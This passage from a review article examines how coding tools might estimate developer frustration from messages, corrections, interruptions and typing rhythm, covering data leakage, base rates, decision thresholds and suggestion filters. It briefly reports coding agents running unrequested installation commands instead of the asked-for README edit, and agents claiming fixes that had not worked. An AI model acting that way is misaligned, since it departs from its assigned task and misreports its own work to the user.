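| *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* | Researchers | Coding conversations | Over 87% agreement | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Users | 1,747 agent sessions | Correlation of 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.29 |
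| Wang and colleagues | Users | 6,474 replies | Correlation of 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.36, with the user's history |
| Saito and colleagues | Users | 824 messages | 26% precision, against 18% by chance | 33% |

The precision in the last row is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Guessing would give 17.8%, the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying reply. GPT-5.1 reached 26% from the user's message alone.

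The difference between the first two rows and the others is large. A correlation of 0.23 means the model's scores account for about 5% of the variation in users' ratings. Some of the difference probably comes from who did the judging, since annotators and models read the same text and rely on similar cues, whereas users also know what they had hoped for. But we can't attribute the whole difference to this, because the studies also differ in subject, conversation length and how common dissatisfaction was.

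Even the observers often disagree with one another. The annotators in the booking study reached a kappa of only 0.48. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators judged which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying, or whether they were about the same. They agreed with each other in 47% of ratings and with two language models in 59%. Both figures measure agreement with annotators rather than with users, so they don't show how well the models judge users' satisfaction or whether they judge it better than people do.

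Users' ratings are imperfect too. According to *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people give much more lenient ratings than their interview answers suggest, and the two are only weakly related. OpenHands users rated only about 5% of interactions, and their average rating was 4.07 out of 5. Low correlations may therefore partly reflect careless or polite ratings. Language models gave harsher ratings than OpenHands users, and one of them, o3, rarely gave five stars.

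None of the three studies with users' ratings measured frustration directly, because the ratings were about the assistant's work.

### What improves the estimates

Giving the judge information about the user helps more than improving its prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave their judge a summary of the same person's ratings on other topics, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person, the correlation rose to 0.36. A much simpler method, which reused the score from a similar moment in the person's history, reached 0.33. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing how strictly someone rates and what they usually expect. Typing detectors similarly need a personal baseline.

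Detecting dissatisfied moments remained difficult. The F1 score was 0.37 with the user's history and 0.17 to 0.30 for the generic judges.

Giving a model more of the conversation can help or hurt its detection of frustration. In the booking study, GPT-4o's overall score (an average of F1 for frustrated and other conversations) was 0.67 when given only the last message and 0.86 when given the whole conversation. With ChatGPT users, adding the previous reply lowered GPT-5.1's precision from 26% to 20%, barely above chance.

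An example from Saito and colleagues may explain part of the drop. After ChatGPT explained how to implement a search function, the user replied with a single line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". The user was not dissatisfied, but the model apparently classified the reply as dissatisfaction because it changed the subject abruptly. Programmers often change the subject this way, while people booking appointments rarely do.

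Comparing a message with the user's previous one worked better than examining it alone, at least for some methods. Saito and colleagues converted the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and used a program that flags unusual cases. Adding the user's previous message raised the program's precision from 20% to 33%. The messages that benefited were short. One user had asked for an Instagram profile text in a whole line of capitals, then replied only "SHORTER", which is an ordinary instruction on its own but abrupt after a longer request.

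The best of the trained classifiers, a small language model called BERT, also reached 33% from the user's message. It reached 32% from ChatGPT's reply alone, so it may have learned which replies tend to disappoint people rather than how disappointed people write. Messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, so the result may overstate how well the classifier would work for new users.

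Chen and colleagues got their best results by extracting 15 features from each session and training an ordinary statistical model on them. The most important features were the sentiment of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the shared repository, which often happens when work is finished. The best correlation was only 0.29, but the combination makes sense because a user's mood depends on both how the conversation goes and whether the work gets done.

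### Corrections, refusals and interruptions

Detecting frustration from users' actions avoids some of the problems of detecting it from their wording. A user's refusal looks the same in the log whether they write in English or German, and users who write politely also stop agents.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann et al., 2026) collected sessions from developers who agreed to share them and sorted the users' objections into three groups. In a correction, the user points out something the agent overlooked, such as an available data field. In a rejection, the user reverts the work and asks for a different approach. In a failure report, the user says, perhaps with a screenshot, that a problem the agent claimed to have fixed is still there.

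The dataset also includes interruptions. In one session, the user asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory notes), but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the original request again, word for word. This is a clear sign of blocked progress, but it doesn't show whether the user was angry or just repeated the request because that was the quickest way to continue.

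*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) defines objections more precisely. It instructs the language model that labels sessions to count a question that casts doubt on the agent's choice, but not the next step in a plan, an answer to the agent's question, or information that the agent could not have had. It also tells the model not to judge from tone alone. This rule is good for finding objections, but by design it excludes some evidence of how the user feels.

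*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined SWE-chat with chat histories from public GitHub repositories, yielding 20,574 sessions that contain prompts, responses and the agents' actions. To find out which objections go with frustration, researchers would also need users' own reports of how they felt.

Refused permission requests are becoming less useful as a signal of frustration. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission requests, so a session with 30 requests would contain about one refusal on average. Anthropic suggests that approving can become a habit, so an approval isn't evidence of contentment either. Auto mode, now the default on several plans, lets the agent proceed without most of these requests, which leaves fewer refusals to count.

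Users can still interrupt an agent in auto mode, and they do so more often as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and found that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the interruption rate at 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. A detector that treated every interruption as frustration would rate the most practised users as almost twice as frustrated as beginners. Experienced users are probably supervising differently, by watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

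The events just before an interruption can help explain why the user stopped the agent. If the agent had been editing the wrong file, that was probably the reason. If it had almost finished a long explanation, the user may have read enough.

*Wink* (2026) describes a code editor that records direct feedback on its coding agent through "Like" and "Dislike" buttons. The paper also lists ways agents go wrong, including loops in which the agent uses the same tool three or more times in a row without progress. An editor could detect such a loop before the user reacts and stop the agent without estimating the user's mood.

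### Repeated requests

When callers in the booking study were frustrated, they often showed it by repeating themselves. About 8% of callers' utterances were near-repeats, compared with 2% in a dataset of conversations staged for research. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues suggest that participants in the staged conversations were more patient because they had no real appointment to lose.

A simple measure of repetition divides the number of different words that two messages share by the number of different words in both together:

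similarity = shared words / all different words

Suppose a programmer writes "Fix the failing date test", and later "Please fix the date test that is failing". The messages share five of their eight distinct words, for a similarity of 0.63. If the programmer instead writes "The parser still breaks on leap years", the only shared word is "the", and the similarity falls to 1/11, or 0.09. That message may describe the same bug, and "still" is a better sign of impatience than the repeated words. Comparing embeddings would help, because they can place sentences with similar meanings close together.

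Exact repeats can also be harmless. A programmer may send "run the tests" twenty times in an afternoon because the work is going well, or resend a prompt after losing the connection. In the booking study, callers negotiating an appointment said "no" to several proposed times without being frustrated, and every method had trouble with these conversations. A repeated request is stronger evidence of frustration when the agent has just failed to carry it out.

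### Abandoned sessions and long ones

An abandoned session is not a reliable sign that the user gave up. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues decided against using hang-ups as labels for frustration because frustrated callers may stay on the line and others may hang up for unrelated reasons. Coding sessions are even harder to interpret, because a call to book an appointment has a clear end, whereas a programmer can leave a session open for days or close it as soon as the code works.

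Frustrated users may send either more messages than usual or fewer. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. On OpenHands, users rated GPT-5 lower than Claude Sonnet 4 and sent it 32% fewer messages. Chen and colleagues think these users gave up sooner. A detector that flags only long sessions would miss frustrated users who leave early.

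The user's next action can help distinguish these possibilities. If they start a new session within a minute and give the same task in more detail, they probably restarted on purpose. If the finished code appears in the repository, the session may have ended because it succeeded. If they write the code by hand, they may have lost patience with the agent or found it quicker to do the last part themselves.

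### Combining the signals

Each signal is weak, so it seems natural to combine them. In the session described at the beginning, the programmer refused an edit, dismissed a permission request and reworded the task. Suppose these actions are respectively 2, 1.5 and 3 times as likely when someone is frustrated as when they are not. If the signals were independent, we could multiply these numbers, making the three actions together 9 times as likely under frustration. For a programmer who is frustrated 10% of the time, that would raise the estimated probability of frustration to 50%.

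The signals are not independent, however. Because the agent edited the wrong file, a calm programmer would also refuse the edit and explain the task again. Once we know about the refusal, the rewording adds much less than a factor of 3. The real estimate would be below 50%. To find out how far below, researchers would need sessions in which calm and frustrated users faced the same mistake.

The swear word is different because the wrong edit doesn't explain it as easily. Many programmers would refuse the edit, but fewer would swear at the agent. Even so, some people swear in every other message, and for them the word may mean very little. A tool could allow for this by comparing the user's language with their own earlier messages, provided that it had kept them. (Analysing the wording of messages may also have a different legal status from analysing typing rhythm.)

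## How accurate an estimate is for one person and for a group

A published accuracy of 75% usually describes a laboratory dataset in which half the samples come from a stressful task, and the researchers may have trained the detector on other samples from the same people. The detector may not be right 75% of the time over a stranger's working day. A tool that judges one programmer at one moment needs much stronger evidence than this. A company that only wants to know whether frustration rose after an update can use a less accurate detector, if it has thousands of sessions and the detector's error rates stay the same.

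### The same people in training and test data

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* explains the problem with four imaginary people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. These speeds are little help in diagnosing anyone new. But suppose researchers record each person ten times, shuffle the 40 recordings, and test a program on some of them after training it on the rest. For a recording at 0.4 metres per second, the program finds others at the same speed, all from a healthy person, and answers correctly. It scores 100% by recognising the walkers, but would score about 50% on unseen people.

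Recognising a programmer helps a model guess whether they are frustrated, because some people report stress most of the time and others almost never. But frustration comes and goes, so identity is only a partial guide, and the timing of a recording can reveal more. Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) warn in *Take it Personally* that a random split can put recordings made within a minute of each other into both the training and the test data. Such recordings look alike and will usually have the same label.

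Researchers call this data leakage, and it is common. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage of some kind in at least 294 papers across 17 fields. In one table of the review *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition*, 28% of the studies divided their data at random.

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducible Stress Prediction Pipeline with Mobile Sensor Data*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They used a public dataset of phone and sensor data from 77 people, who had reported their stress several times a day for a week. The type of model stayed the same, and only the way of dividing the data changed:

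| Training and test data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Shuffled, with the same people in both | 0.650 |
| Same people, with later data for testing | 0.588 |
| Different groups of people | 0.562 |
| One unseen person at a time | 0.518 |

An AUC of 0.518 means the model ranked a stressed moment above an unstressed one in about 52% of pairs, barely better than chance. Almost half of the total drop occurred when the model was tested on later data from the same people it was trained on, although it also had less training data in that test.

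The last two tests both used people who were not in the training data. When a model is scored on a whole group, though, it can gain by telling stressed people from calm ones, which may explain the higher group score. Scored on one person at a time, it has to tell when that person is stressed and when they are calm, as a coding tool would.

Zhang and colleagues also tried predicting stress from only the person's previous answer. This reached an AUC of 0.570, close to the 0.580 of their best sensor-only model. If a tool occasionally prompts users to report how they feel, the last answer may therefore be about as informative as the telemetry.

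The clearest comparison for typing comes from the 116-person experiment in *The Effect of Socially Evaluated Multitasking Stress on Typing Rhythms*. Lau (2019) describes it in more detail in *Exploring keystroke dynamics for insider threat detection*. Lau trained a classifier on half of each person's typing, both calm and stressed, and it classified an average of 89.5% of the phrases in the other half correctly. When Lau trained on everyone else and tested on the person left out, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

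A model of one person has a real advantage, so leakage does not explain the whole 30-point drop. Everyone had at least nine timing features that changed by more than 10% under stress, but no feature changed in the same direction for everybody. Lau also looked for groups of people who shared a pattern of changes and found none.

Still, accuracy would probably be lower than 89.5% in everyday use. The stressed typing always followed the calm typing in the same sitting, so practice or a shift in posture could have helped the classifier separate the two. Lau chose an easy phrase to limit the effect of practice. Training the classifier on typing from one day and testing it on typing from another would show how much of the accuracy lasts.

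Some of the largest drops in accuracy on new people come from speech research. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) repeated a published experiment on recognising emotions in recorded voices, then ran it again with test speakers who were not in the training data. Accuracy fell from 92% to 54% on a dataset with ten speakers, from 83% to 39% on one with 24, and from 85% to 26% on one with four. The original test data also included slightly altered copies of training recordings, so the change of speakers may not account for all of these drops.

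A classifier can be almost as accurate on new people as on those it was trained on, yet do much worse by other measures. The body-sensor study by Girardi and colleagues classified 23 developers' feelings as pleasant or unpleasant. Accuracy was 72% when the same developers were in the training and test data, and 69% when the test developers were new. But 68% of the feelings were unpleasant, so always predicting "unpleasant" would have been almost as accurate. Precision, which appears to be an average over the two categories, fell from 0.68 to 0.48.

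### Labels that follow the task

A person-independent test does not prevent every kind of leakage. Several brain-signal datasets assign one emotion to each video clip, and all participants watch the same clips. A model that recognises the clip from the brain activity of someone it was not trained on can therefore get the label right without detecting any emotion.

*How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) found that three published models carried enough information to identify which clip a person had been shown at six to fifteen times the rate of chance. When the models' classifiers were tested on new people, accuracy was 2 to 44 percentage points lower for clips left out of the classifiers' training data than for clips included in it, depending on the model and dataset. The real loss may be larger, because an earlier stage of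 each model had already processed every clip. This check is impossible in experiments that use only one clip for each emotion.

In typing experiments, the assigned task can cause the same problem. In *Towards Participant-Independent Stress Detection Using Instrumented Peripherals* (2023), Silva, Wang and Gutierrez-Osuna criticise the common practice of inducing stress with time pressure. People in a hurry type differently whether or not they feel stressed, so a detector based on typing speed may only be detecting hurry.

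Silva and colleagues ran a more careful experiment in which 25 people described paintings on each of four days. Each day they spent ten minutes working under easy conditions and ten minutes under hard ones, when mental arithmetic interrupted them about every 30 seconds. The researchers excluded keystrokes made during the interruptions and the five keystrokes after each one. Using key timings alone, the classifier correctly classified about 68% of the ten-minute blocks from people it had not been trained on.

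That figure is for whole blocks of up to ten minutes of writing, which is far more typing than a few prompts to an agent. It also comes from the best combination of timing features, which the researchers apparently chose by comparing test results. Accuracy was 65% with all the timing features. Adding pressure sensors under the keyboard raised the best result to 74%, but ordinary keyboards do not have them.

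Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this experiment came from the task participants were given. On a seven-point scale, participants rated themselves only 0.44 points more agitated and 0.26 points less pleased after the hard writing task, so some of them may have been quite calm.

To see how much this can matter, imagine 400 blocks of typing:

| | Felt stressed | Did not feel stressed |
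|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 140 | 60 |
| Easy task | 40 | 160 |

Suppose a detector responds only to the task and flags 75% of the hard blocks and 25% of the easy ones. It is 75% accurate at telling hard blocks from easy ones, but only 62.5% accurate at telling whether the person felt stressed, because it flags 115 of the 180 stressed blocks and leaves 135 of the other 220 unflagged.

Better labels do not make predictions accurate if the signal is too weak. *Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?* also reports predictions of participants' own ratings of their feelings and, in the laboratory, of their heart rate and skin conductance. These predictions were no better than guessing the average.

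### From acted and induced emotion to daily life

Many speech datasets use recordings of actors, and an actor playing anger makes it easy to recognise. Induced emotions are real, but experimenters choose films and tasks they expect to produce a clear reaction. Kunc and colleagues argue that everyday feelings differ markedly from these in intensity and clarity.

The paper's own study used pulse recordings from smartwatches that people wore in daily life. A neural network first learned the general patterns of a pulse from more than two million unlabelled ten-second recordings. When it was then used to recognise physical activity in people it had not seen, its performance was almost five times that of simple baselines. It did no better than naive guessing at recognising intense emotions in 24 unseen people. A poor sensor or a poor network is unlikely to explain the failure, since both worked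 for activity. Adding the person's own labelled data helped more than the general training did.

The eight-week study of 36 office workers by Naegelin and colleagues gives the closest figures from a real workplace. For people not in the training data, predictions from mouse, keyboard and heart data had a rank correlation of 0.078 with self-reported stress. Personal models using only mouse and keyboard data reached an average of 0.188, or 0.296 after the researchers optimised the choice of model and features. Even 0.296 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the rankings, and choosing among many models can inflate the result.

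These studies have few participants, which makes their averages uncertain. The samples in *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition* range from one person to 104. Lau says earlier typing studies typically had 15 to 20 people and doubts that such small samples are reliable. In Girardi and colleagues' study of 23 developers, accuracy on people the detector had not been trained on averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If that standard deviation describes the variation between developers, the 95% margin of error around the average is about 11 points either way. In that case, the detector could be clearly useful for developers in general, or worse than always giving the same answer.

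### One correct alarm in four

Suppose a coding tool has a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 75%. This is generous for typing data from unseen people. The tool examines 1,000 windows, and the programmer is frustrated in 10% of them:

| | Frustrated | Not frustrated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| No alarm | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 75 of the 300 alarms are correct, so the positive predictive value is 25%. The detector is right in 750 windows, and a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 900. But the detector is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of frustration from 10% to 25%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to under 4%.

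In a laboratory experiment with equal numbers of frustrated and calm windows, 75% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If frustration occurred in only 2% of windows, about 6% would be correct. For 75% to be correct at a base rate of 10%, the detector could raise only 25 false alarms in 900 calm windows, a specificity of about 97%.

We can repeat the calculation for Lau's result on unseen people. If sensitivity and specificity were both 59%, there would be 59 correct alarms and 369 false ones. An alarm would raise the probability of frustration from 10% to about 14%, which is little reason to interrupt someone.

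Waiting for a second alarm only partly guards against false alarms, because whatever caused the first one, such as a new keyboard or a difficult file, is often still there in the next window.

### Correcting a group's rate

A detector that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still give a good estimate of how common frustration is, because false alarms occur at a predictable rate. Let *p* be the true rate. The alarms come from frustrated cases that the detector catches and calm cases that it wrongly flags:

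observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, the observed rate is 30%, so *p* = (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 10%. The correction recovers the true rate but doesn't show which alarms were correct.

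Suppose a company releases a new version of its agent and frustration rises from 10% to 12% of sessions. If the detector classifies each session once, the share it flags rises from 30% to 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.88, or 31%. The increase is one point instead of two because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.5.

A standard formula gives the number of sessions needed for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level:

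*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.69) / (0.31 − 0.30)²

The answer is about 33,000 sessions. With a perfect detector, which would show 10% and 12%, about 3,800 would be enough. A widely used coding tool could collect 33,000 sessions quickly, but a team of eight could not. With ten sessions per person, the team's corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so a true rate of 10% could easily be estimated as 0% or 30%.

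The formula assumes independent sessions, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) cites work by Bolle and colleagues showing that error margins in biometric tests are too narrow when researchers ignore this. The usual adjustment multiplies the required number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of sessions per person and *r* is the correlation between them. With 20 sessions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, and the company needs almost 160,000 sessions per version. If the same people try both versions, comparing each person with themselves can reduce that number.

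### Errors in the error rates

Collecting more sessions doesn't help if the company has the wrong figure for specificity. If it enters 75% into the formula and observes alarms in 30% of sessions, it gets a true rate of 10%. But the true rate is about 6% if specificity is really 73%, and about 13% if it is 77%. To measure specificity to within two points, the company would need about 1,800 independent moments that users had labelled as calm. With the rates in the example, even a group with no frustration should trigger alarms in 25% of sessions, so an observed rate of 20% would give a "true" rate of −10%, an impossible result that is a useful warning.

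An error matters less when comparing two versions if it is the same for both. With Claude Code's keyword search, for example, a rise in matches still means a rise in frustration, although the estimated increase in frustration may be the wrong size.

The comparison fails when the error rates change from one version to the next. For example, if the new version gives longer answers, calm users may take longer to reply because they are reading. A detector that treats long pauses as a sign of frustration will then flag more calm users as frustrated. If specificity falls from 75% to 74% and frustration stays at 10%, the observed rate rises to 30.9%. A real increase in frustration to 12% would produce almost the same rate, 31%, so the company might withdraw a good update by mistake.

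Updates to coding agents often change user behaviour, for example by removing permission requests that people used to refuse. To separate a change in mood from a change in the estimate's error rates, the company would have to ask a random sample of users how they felt under each version, then recalculate sensitivity and specificity for both.

### Disability, language, typing skill and keyboards

Error rates may also differ between groups of people using the same version. Suppose frustration occurs in 10% of sessions in each of two groups, but specificity is 75% in one and 60% in the other, perhaps because people in the second group make more corrections when they are calm. The detector raises alarms in 30% of the first group's sessions and 43.5% of the second's, and only about one in six of the second group's alarms is correct. An analyst who applied the first group's error rates to both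 would estimate that the second group was frustrated in 37% of sessions.

There is little evidence on how large such differences are. Typing studies rarely, if ever, publish separate error rates by disability, first language or typing skill. Yang and Qin (2025), in *Identify user features impacting keystroke, mouse and touchscreen dynamics*, surveyed 107 people about what affects their use of keyboards, mice and touchscreens. Their analysis identified language proficiency, skill with the devices, familiarity with the software, hand habits, gender, emotion and the urgency of the task. These results suggest which groups to compare, but a questionnaire cannot measure how often a detector is wrong about each group.

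Some experiments exclude the people most likely to reveal a problem. Lau's experiment excluded people diagnosed with, or taking medication for, neurological, anxiety or sleep disorders, among other conditions. This made the effect of stress easier to isolate, but even the 59% therefore does not apply to a programmer with a tremor or an anxiety disorder. Silva and colleagues required fluent English and excluded their one left-handed participant from the mouse analysis.

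Differences in accuracy between individuals can be mostly chance when each person contributes little data. Using typing and pressure data, Silva and colleagues' classifier was right at least 85% of the time for ten participants and less than 60% of the time for three. But nearly everyone contributed just eight blocks, and with so few, chance alone would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of about 15 percentage points between participants. The actual figure was 14.7, so we can't tell whether the classifier worked better for some participants than for others.

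Most evidence on how changing keyboards affects typing data comes from studies of identifying typists. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026) warns that typing patterns learned on a phone may not apply to a tablet. Even after adapting to the second device, its system has an equal error rate of 14.2%, meaning that when it is set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it rejects the right person 14.2% of the time and accepts the wrong person 14.2% of the time. A change of keyboard might reduce an emotion detector's accuracy more, because emotion affects typing much less than who is typing does.

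A personal baseline would correct for someone who always types slowly or makes many corrections. It works less well when the cause varies from day to day, as with a painful wrist or a second language used only in prompts. Someone who dictates may produce almost no keystrokes to compare. Detectors that use the wording of prompts avoid problems with hands and keyboards but have problems with language instead. For example, the keyword search missed swearing in German.

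### The dispute over outward signs of emotion

Better tests and larger samples can improve estimates only to a limited extent if people show the same emotion in different ways. Psychologists disagree about whether they do, and most of their evidence concerns facial expressions.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed research on the common view that each of six basic emotions has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. They concluded that people make these expressions more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough to reveal what they feel. For example, adults scowl in only about 30% of cases when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Barrett is a leading advocate of the constructionist view, which holds that an emotion has no fixed bodily signature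 and depends on the person's past experience and the situation.

Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) responded in *Mapping the Passions* that a test of six emotions and six facial expressions is too narrow to settle whether expressions are informative. They argued that people can distinguish dozens of emotions from combinations of signals in the face, voice and body, and that large statistical models could find patterns the older studies missed.

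The two sides disagree mainly about what the 30% figure implies. A sign that appears in 30% of angry moments and 10% of other moments would miss most anger and raise many false alarms, but it could still help to estimate how anger changes across a large group. Cowen and colleagues would add more signals, which a coding tool could do by combining typing with prompts and test results. On the constructionist view, the tool would also need to account for the person and the situation.

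Results about faces don't transfer directly to typing. People use facial expressions to communicate and may exaggerate or suppress them for an audience, but hardly anyone slows their typing to show annoyance. Kunc and colleagues extend the constructionist argument to physical responses to emotion, citing evidence that these vary widely between people and situations. Lau found no shared sign of stress in typing, which is consistent with this.

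If the signs differ between people but stay the same within each person, personal models should eventually work well. Lau's 89.5% seems to support this, but it comes from one phrase and one sitting per person. Naegelin and colleagues' personal models achieved only weak correlations over eight weeks of ordinary office work. This could be because a person's own signs also change with the situation, or because the self-reports were inaccurate. We can't yet tell which.

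## How coding assistants can adapt to an estimated state

Suppose that at 23:15 in the session described at the start, the coding tool estimates a 25% chance that the programmer is frustrated. It could do nothing, or it could respond in one of these ways:

| Response | Example | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back a suggestion | Stop offering completions for a few minutes | Products and studies, based on whether the user is likely to accept |
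| Shorten an answer | Give the fix without the explanation | Proposal |
| Change approach | Undo the edit and look for the right file | Trials of tutoring systems; a proposal for coding agents |
| Ask a question | "Shall I start again from the failing test?" | Products ask about the task; a research prototype asked whether help was welcome |
| Propose a break | Suggest continuing tomorrow | Products, mostly based on timers |
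| Call in a person | Offer to message a colleague | Proposal |

The products show that these responses are easy to build, but not that they help tired or frustrated people. It also isn't clear how some of the responses should work. A tired programmer may prefer a shorter answer, while one whose agent keeps editing the wrong file may want a longer answer that explains why.

A tool may not need to estimate the user's feelings to decide when to change its approach. If the user has refused two edits to the same file, the tool should look for another file whether the user is furious or calm. Calling in a colleague takes up the colleague's time and reveals that the user is struggling, so the tool should at most offer to do it.

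### When acting is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that the user is in the state, *b* the benefit of acting if they are, and *c* the cost of acting if they are not. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is positive when *p* × (*b* + *c*) is greater than *c*, which gives the rule:

act if *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If pausing the agent to offer a new plan saves a frustrated programmer two minutes and delays a calm one by one minute, the threshold for pausing is a 1 / (2 + 1), or one-third, probability of frustration. The alarms in the earlier 1,000-window example are right only 25% of the time, so they do not justify the pause. The 75 correct alarms would save 150 minutes and the 225 false ones would waste 225, a net loss of 75 minutes.

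A better detector would help, but so would a less disruptive action. If a calm programmer could dismiss the offer in 20 seconds, the threshold would fall to 14%, and the same alarms would be worth acting on.

The rule simplifies one that Horvitz derived in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a prototype that estimated from a user's email whether they wanted to schedule an appointment. Horvitz assigned values to acting and not acting, both when the user wants help and when they don't. The benefit *b* is the difference in value between acting and not acting when the user wants help, and *c* is the corresponding difference when they don't.

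Both numbers depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut let users change these values or set the thresholds directly.

*b* is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on the response as well as the state. A programmer who is definitely frustrated may still gain nothing from a sympathetic message. Only trials of the response itself can provide a realistic value.

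### Holding back code suggestions

Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, tested a filter in a VS Code plug-in at their research centre. Before calling the language model, the plug-in estimated the chance that the developer would accept a suggestion. It called the model only if the chance was above 10%. The estimate used:

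- typing speed and pauses
- lines added, file size and the number of open files
- undo, quick fixes (corrections that the editor offers) and other commands
- warnings, errors and a score for the complexity of the code
- suggestions accepted and rejected earlier in the session

The plug-in has to parse the surrounding code to compute the complexity score and keeps only the score, although Al Awad and colleagues describe the filter as never inspecting code.

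The model is a set of decision trees built with CatBoost and trained on data from 2,318 suggestions, of which developers had accepted 426. A suggestion counted as rejected if the developer requested another one or did nothing for 30 seconds, so some slow readers may still have been considering suggestions that were counted as rejected.

On 464 held-out suggestions, the model's AUC was 0.726. The filter would have blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers rejected and 3.5% of those they accepted, or about 161 in total, including only three accepted ones. This would have raised the acceptance rate from 18% to about 27%. Blocking suggestions at random would have left the rate at 18%, so the gain came from the model's predictions.

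The results in real use looked even better:

| | Before the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a suggestion | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Requests blocked | 0 | 768 |
| Calls to the language model | 2,319 | 1,422 |
| Suggestions accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Accepted per call | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| Accepted per request | 18.4% | 22.2% |

The filter avoided 35% of the calls, which saves computing power regardless of how the developers felt. But it can't account for the whole rise in acceptance. The number of suggestions accepted per request also rose, and blocking suggestions can't cause that by itself. If developers had been as willing to accept suggestions as before, they would have accepted about 403 in the second period. Even if the filter had blocked 768 requests without losing any of those acceptances, the acceptance rate would have been 28%, below the observed 34%.

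Something else must have changed. Most of the developers were new to AI plug-ins and may have learned to use this one better, or their tasks may have become more suitable. Seeing fewer bad suggestions may also have made them take the remaining ones more seriously, which would be a benefit of the filter. Al Awad and colleagues compared two periods without random assignment, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

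Only nine of the 25 people invited used the plug-in regularly. The reported *p*-value is below 10⁻²⁶, but the test wrongly treats suggestions to the same few people as independent.

The filter predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion now, but nobody recorded how the developers felt. The strongest predictor was how many recent suggestions they had accepted. Developers also accepted more suggestions when their typing was slow or interrupted than when it was fast and steady. Someone whose typing slows because they are tired might therefore receive more suggestions when they may be less able to check them.

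If the filter relies on recent acceptances, a run of poor suggestions could also make it block more requests. The developer would then have fewer chances to accept a suggestion and bring the acceptance rate back up.

Under the decision rule, a 10% threshold is right when *c* / (*b* + *c*) is 0.1, meaning the benefit of a useful suggestion is nine times the harm of an unwanted one. Al Awad and colleagues didn't measure the benefit or the harm. They set the threshold low to avoid blocking useful suggestions, which is sensible when developers can easily ignore a bad one.

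Commercial tools also hold back suggestions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its completion model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds a target, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*. Cursor reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer.

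A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that suggestions are useful. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that optimising Copilot for acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code. Al Awad and colleagues don't report this measure for their filter.

### A light that tells colleagues to wait

Other people interrupt programmers too. *Reducing Interruptions at Work* (Züger, Corley and colleagues, 2017) describes FlowLight, a small lamp on a worker's desk or office wall that is green when the worker is available, red when they are busy and flashing red when they should not be disturbed. Züger and colleagues installed it for 449 people at a multinational company.

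The program measured keyboard and mouse activity without recording which keys people pressed. In one version, it added up the last three minutes of activity and compared the total with the person's activity on previous days. Totals in the top 9% turned the light red, and those in the top 4% made it flash. Early users complained that a 20-second burst of typing could make them look busy, so later versions required activity over a longer period.

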